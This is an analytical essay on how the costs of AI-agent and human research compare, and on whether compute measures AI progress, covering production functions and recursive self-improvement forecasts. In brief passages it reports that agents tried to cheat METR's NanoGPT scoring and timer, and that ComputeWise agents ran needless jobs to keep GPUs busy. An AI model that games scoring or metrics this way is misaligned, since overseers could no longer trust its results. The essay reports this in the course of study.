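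Supervision makes a bigger difference because one hour of it can cost nearly half as much as a whole Opus 5.5 attempt. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) kept an unusually complete record of their supervision in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. Their agent spent ten weeks designing an image-recognition network and used about 2,400 GPU hours in around 150 jobs. It chose every experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the results.

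People intervened at nine points, including the initial brief and the decision to stop. They stopped the agent from repeatedly checking the job queue, gave it access to the literature, moved it to harder datasets, and told it to look for structural changes when it got stuck. Before the final phase, they gave it five example research directions, and it tried adaptations of all five.

Safdar and Saadeldin list what each intervention changed but not how long it took. At $2.50 an hour, 2,400 GPU hours would cost roughly $6,000, though the cluster mixed several generations of chips. Fifty hours of supervision at $119 an hour would cost about the same, and that is only five hours a week for ten weeks. A project that reports 2,400 GPU hours could therefore have spent most of its money on either chips or people.

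Preparing the problem takes human work too. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each TasteVal task took 30 hours to design and implement, worth $3,570 at their experts' salary. This work gives both people and agents a clear goal and a fast, reliable score, and its cost is small compared with that of an expert's attempt but large compared with that of an agent's. A benchmark spreads the cost over many attempts, but a research group that needs only one answer has to pay all of it, which lowers the ratio in the table to about three.

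METR also had to split up the NanoGPT program and lock the timer and scoring code after agents tried to cheat. Counting that work as part of the effort agents require seems fair if people can use the original program honestly.

Failed attempts can raise the cost of either human or AI research. Getting the best expert result on a TasteVal task would have meant hiring about three experts without knowing which would do best, so the published $9,123 understates the cost of the standard that the models had to meet. The NanoGPT contributors included failed ideas in their estimates, but METR has no figures for people who never set a record. When someone reports one successful agent run out of ten, the reported cost should include all ten.

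Idle GPU time matters more when GPUs account for a larger share of the total cost. The median model attempt on TasteVal took 48 hours from start to finish, so renting the GPU throughout would have cost $120, compared with $100 for the busy hours alone. No human attempt reached the 120-hour limit, so the GPU would have cost less than $300, about 3% of the total. In ComputeWise, by contrast, GPU time made up almost all of the cost, and agents left the GPUs idle for 26% of that time.

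Token costs can change quickly without any change in the research. In preliminary tests, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the Researcher's model fees to about a fifth, with no difference in performance, through a small adjustment that made the software reuse stored text more efficiently. Costs also vary widely between models. With the planning program of Pakhomov and colleagues, typical token costs ranged from $0.17 a run for Claude Haiku 5.5 on the cheapest task to $183 for GPT-6 Astra on the most expensive. An AI company that runs its own model also has different costs from a customer who pays list prices.

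### Are agents getting more expensive relative to people?

The argument that AI agents' costs are rising relative to humans' starts from how evaluators measure progress. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR sets token limits high enough for the success rate to level off, so the time horizon shows what a model can do with very little regard to cost.

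Agents' returns diminish as they approach the longest tasks they can manage, so those tasks may also be the most expensive per hour of human work replaced. If the length of these tasks triples in a year while the cost of completing them grows fivefold, agents become less competitive on them even though the trend in task length looks excellent. METR's review of capability measures quotes *The Price of Progress*, a study by Hans Gundlach's team, which concludes that the best available performance continues to require higher spending.

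The opposing argument is that the price of any fixed level of capability falls dramatically over time, as Gundlach's team also found. On some tasks, a newer model succeeds where an older one would have failed at almost any price. On NanoGPT, for example, GPT-5 made no real improvement with its budget, while Opus 4.8 matched people at budgets up to $3,300.

Both arguments can be right at once. In the invented example below, a person costs $120 an hour.

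| Agent and task | Agent's cost | Human cost | Agent's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's agent, two-hour task | $20 | $240 | 8% |
| This year's agent, two-hour task | $5 | $240 | 2% |
| This year's agent, ten-hour task | $400 | $1,200 | 33% |

The relative cost of the two-hour task fell by three quarters, while that of the longest feasible task quadrupled. Research groups with a steady supply of problems like the two-hour task benefit from the fall. Because of the rise, agents may not take over ever longer projects until some time after they can complete them, when using them makes financial sense.

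Experiment compute complicates both arguments, because cheaper tokens don't make a training run cheaper. If Opus 5.5's model fees on TasteVal fell to a fifth of their current level and nothing else changed, GPU time would rise from 35% to 73% of the cost of an attempt. GPU hours would then predict the cost of an agent's research much better, but they wouldn't predict its quality any better.

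## Compute as a measure of research progress

Companies that build leading AI models spend billions of dollars a year on research compute, and outsiders often judge how fast AI is advancing by how fast that compute grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that research and development (R&D) took roughly half of its compute that year. At that rate, R&D used about 21 million H100 hours a day, nearly 80 times the total for the original work on multi-token prediction.

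Compute measures a laboratory's input to research rather than the progress it makes. Doubling the GPU hours might double the progress, add a little to it or add nothing, depending on how the researchers use the hours and what they have left to discover.

### A production function for research

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

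*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *F* is effective research, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research effort, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but below 1 the scarcer input limits research, and at 0 it alone determines the output. At 1 the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

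Suppose a laboratory doubles its GPUs and hires nobody. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, so *F* also starts at 1. If σ is 2.58, *F* rises to (0.5 × 2^0.613 + 0.5)^1.63, or 1.47, perhaps because the researchers now run every variant instead of working out which is most promising. If σ is 0, *F* stays at 1 because the researchers already had as many experiments as they could design and interpret.

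| σ | *F* with twice the compute | *F* with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The first three rows are close together after one doubling, so a laboratory could grow for a year or two without learning much about σ. They are far apart after a hundredfold increase. Because the weights are equal, the last column also applies when effort grows a hundredfold and compute stays fixed. This is roughly what would happen if AI systems took over research faster than companies could buy chips.

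Effective research isn't yet progress. Whitfill and Wu assume that

improvement in algorithms per year = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

where *A* is the current quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and λ is at most 1 because people working in parallel get in each other's way. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. With φ at 0.5, for example, a laboratory whose algorithms have become ten times better gets only 32% of the earlier percentage growth from the same *F*. Its compute could stay constant, or even rise, while its progress slowed.

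### Two opposite estimates of substitution

Whitfill and Wu studied whether AI systems could improve their own algorithms at an explosive rate on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, this can happen when φ + λ exceeds 1, and earlier research hasn't settled whether it does. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute eventually caps *F*, and an explosion requires φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

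They estimated σ from the way laboratories responded to prices. A laboratory that minimises its costs will choose

ln(*K*/*L*) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The estimate of σ was 2.58, based on 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with staff numbers used for *L*. Each tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages was associated with about 380 times as much compute per employee, so compute and people look like good substitutes.

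But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those models keep growing. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced *K* with the number of such experiments a laboratory could run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra effort would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

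The same records can suggest that compute substitutes easily for researchers or that it doesn't, depending on whether compute is measured in raw terms or in large experiments. In a hypothetical case, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory buys 380 times as much of it per researcher, and its largest training run grows a thousandfold. Measured in raw compute, the increase suggests easy substitution. Measured in large experiments, the price of each rose a hundredfold relative to wages, yet the number per researcher fell only to 0.38 of its old level. That implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.2, which means the laboratory could not easily replace experiments with researchers.

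Both estimates are open to doubt. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't change σ, but it does. The second estimate has the weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio were constant but not a third, the constant in the regression would absorb the error, but a ratio that changed over time would bias both estimates. The assumption also holds the number of large experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the R² of 0.98 is little evidence for that regression.

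Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that matters for their question. Using only the years since 2020 gave 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.65.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these findings inconclusive and suggests an experiment in which laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute. It would be cheaper to vary AI labour instead of human labour, and cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves the possible shortage of experiment compute to future research.

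### When progress would sustain itself

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would make progress accelerate with no growth in human labour or compute. They measure algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and derive this condition:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

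Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Research effort here combines people, AI researchers and experiment compute.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. The growth rate of effort is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. Nobody outside the laboratories knows those shares, but they have little effect on the average as long as staff and chips grow at about the same rate.

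They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general measure of what models can do. Doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. In the formula's units, this effect is 6.5, so the condition holds if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual figure is estimated at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

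Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. It also covers only human work, which is one part of research. If staff account for a third of R&D spending, a fourfold gain in their productivity is a 1.6-fold gain in research effort under the weighting rule above, or about 3% per point.

Other uncertainties could push the result past the threshold. The condition depends on what the next ECI point contributes, whereas 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the current figure would be 17%. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is assumed to grow, for which Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates. The threshold would be 18% if efficiency grew 2.5 times a year, but 7% at the highest estimate of ten times a year, which is below their estimate of the actual gain. The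 calculation is therefore weak evidence that progress isn't yet sustaining itself, and it is of little use for predicting next year.

The last term of the condition is less certain than it looks, because some algorithmic gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory can train larger models, so AI researchers could develop many excellent methods that nobody has the chips to use.

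### Putting TasteVal's rate into forecasts

A forecast based on available compute also needs an estimate of how much progress each unit of compute produces and how that amount changes. Jaffe and Sherburn use the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI development by the AI Futures Project, to show how much this matters. Once AI does all the programming, the simulated pace of AI development depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves.

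On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025. In the simulation's settings, which Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, it doubles about every 8 points. Ten more ECI points would make experiments about 4.5 times as productive at TasteVal's rate and 2.4 times as productive at Kokotajlo's. Jaffe and Sherburn changed only the doubling rate and ran 10,000 simulations.

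| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Chance that better taste alone keeps speeding up progress | 51% | 88% |

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that these are naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the recent rate continues throughout the simulation, and that taste improves as fast per ECI point in leading laboratories as it does on TasteVal's small, easily scored tasks. They also assume that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate. If those skills lag, superintelligence would arrive later than the second column shows.

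The 95% interval for TasteVal's rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points per doubling, which includes the 8 points that Kokotajlo had assumed. The benchmark data are therefore compatible with leaving the forecast unchanged.

Jaffe and Sherburn also add taste to the condition for self-sustaining progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more capable AI helps research only by making each unit of inference compute do more. If AI also designs better experiments, each unit of experiment compute yields more as well, by about 15% per ECI point at TasteVal's rate. The condition becomes roughly

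experiments' share of spending × 0.151 + inference's share × γ > 0.154

where γ is now the gain in research work per unit of inference compute from one more ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 0.15 to 0.3.

In a fully automated laboratory the two shares add up to 1, and any γ above about 0.21 satisfies the condition for almost any split. But if people take a third of the spending and experiments take half, γ would have to be about 0.47, well outside the range. The calculation also assumes that the estimate of γ doesn't already include better experimental taste. If it does, the same improvement is counted twice.

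### How laboratories divide their compute

These models require data on what laboratories use their compute for, and there is little public evidence. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the R&D compute spending of two Chinese developers, taken from their stock-market filings, with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
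|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The filings don't give the cost of the final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from each model's estimated FLOP, with wide ranges for utilisation and the price of a GPU hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

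The remaining 77–90% of compute covers experiments, generating training data, and training unreleased models. A company that could copy the leaders' methods should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax may fit this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to test it.

More recent figures separate R&D compute from compute for serving customers, but don't separate experiments from final training runs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and an estimated 66% or more went to training, research and Anthropic's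 own use of Claude. This larger share includes both experiment compute and the inference compute used by AI researchers, and probably office work too.

Inference may be the fastest-growing part of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 announcement from OpenAI that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. No laboratory has published the share of its R&D spending that goes to inference, and Cunningham and colleagues list this among the figures they would most like to see.

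### What distorts a compute series

Someone who wants to use GPU hours as an index of research progress would at least have to correct them for what the hours achieved:

effective experiment compute = GPU hours × chip speed × research share × non-redundant share × compute multiplier

In the invented laboratory below, GPU hours triple in a year while effective experiment compute grows more than fivefold.

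| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 10 million | 30 million |
| Chip speed (H100 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share used for research | 65% | 50% |
| Share of research that isn't redundant | 80% | 60% |
| Compute multiplier | 1 | 2 |
| Effective experiment compute, in H100 hours | 5.2 million | 27 million |

If its researchers had not improved, the laboratory's effective compute would have grown only 2.6-fold, less than its GPU hours did. An outsider who sees only the first row can't tell whether the researchers improved.

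Because chips get faster, measured growth in compute depends heavily on the unit. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, a roughly tenfold rise. Epoch AI converts this to a rise from about 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly seventeenfold. A count of physical chips would probably give a different figure, and so does spending, because prices change. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts compute spending growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's research is advancing faster.

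A company's total compute also rises when it gains customers. OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its compute to R&D in 2025 than in 2024, so its total compute grew faster than its research compute. Totals for the whole field are an even worse measure of research compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, let alone to their experiments.

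Much of the data on companies' compute is secret. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and its interval for OpenAI is 1.3 to 2.2 million, so nobody outside the companies can be confident which had more. These estimates cover all uses. An index of research compute would also need the share used for research, and Anthropic, which runs its chips as one shared pool, doesn't disclose how it decides that share.

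Secrecy also leads competitors to repeat each other's work. When five laboratories independently discover that the same idea fails, a field-wide total of GPU hours includes the hours from all five, although the field has learned only one thing. But repeating an experiment can expose a mistake, so not all of this repetition is waste.

The compute multiplier is the hardest factor to correct for, because it changes fast and outsiders can measure it only on benchmarks. If researchers get twice as much from each GPU hour as they did last year, their effective compute has doubled even if they use the same number of hours.

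Publishing the index could also change what it measures. If funders or investors reward GPU hours, a laboratory can improve its standing by running jobs that nobody needs. The AI agents in ComputeWise did much the same when researchers told them to keep every GPU busy. A government limit on research compute would instead encourage laboratories to report less or to relabel experiments as product use.

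### Other measures of progress

Several alternatives measure something closer to output. The table compares them with GPU hours.

| Measure | Does buying more chips raise it? | Can outsiders check it? | How to raise it without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | Yes | Rarely | Run unneeded jobs |
| Compute saved at equal performance | No | Only where training compute is public | Compare with a badly tuned old method |
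| Time to a fixed loss | No, if the hardware is fixed | Yes | Fit the program to the exact target |
| Capability index | Yes | Mostly, by testing the models | Train for the benchmarks |
| Laboratories' own automation measures | Possibly | No | Merge more code than the work needs |

Compute saved at equal performance comes closest to what researchers mean by a better method. TasteVal's compute multiplier applies this measure to researchers instead of models. Jaffe and Sherburn chose it partly because forecasters can use it directly and because a model's score doesn't change when new models arrive. They rejected statistical methods that infer one underlying ability from many results, because new data can change earlier scores. They also rejected time horizons, which would require a pass mark for each task and human results at every level of difficulty.

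Cunningham and colleagues cite widely varying estimates of the annual saving in compute for models, from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for all stages of training at leading laboratories. The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages and scales, and partly because there is little data on training compute since 2024.

Measuring training time to a fixed loss avoids that scarcity because anyone with the right hardware can repeat the test. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But matching GPT-2's loss doesn't measure progress in later stages of training, and it misses gains that appear only in larger models. The test may also stop being informative as the remaining improvements become specific to that small network.

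A capability index covers far more of what models can do, but it rises with spending as well as research. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, tripling either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 ECI points, so a lab can raise its score by buying more compute even without new ideas. Separating the two effects requires knowing the training compute, so secret totals are a problem here too. A single index can also hide uneven progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will speed up work with easily checked results, such as optimising code, well before it produces broader advances.

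The laboratories' own measures come from inside the research process, which outsiders can't observe. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That is twice the productivity gain its engineers described in the survey, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code are easy to count, but engineers can merge more of them without speeding up research.

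Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more informative because it involves judgement. Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. An independent evaluator with access to the same decisions could check that result. The hundredfold rise in OpenAI's coding inference measures how much compute agents used, not what they achieved, so it has the same flaw as GPU hours as a measure of progress.
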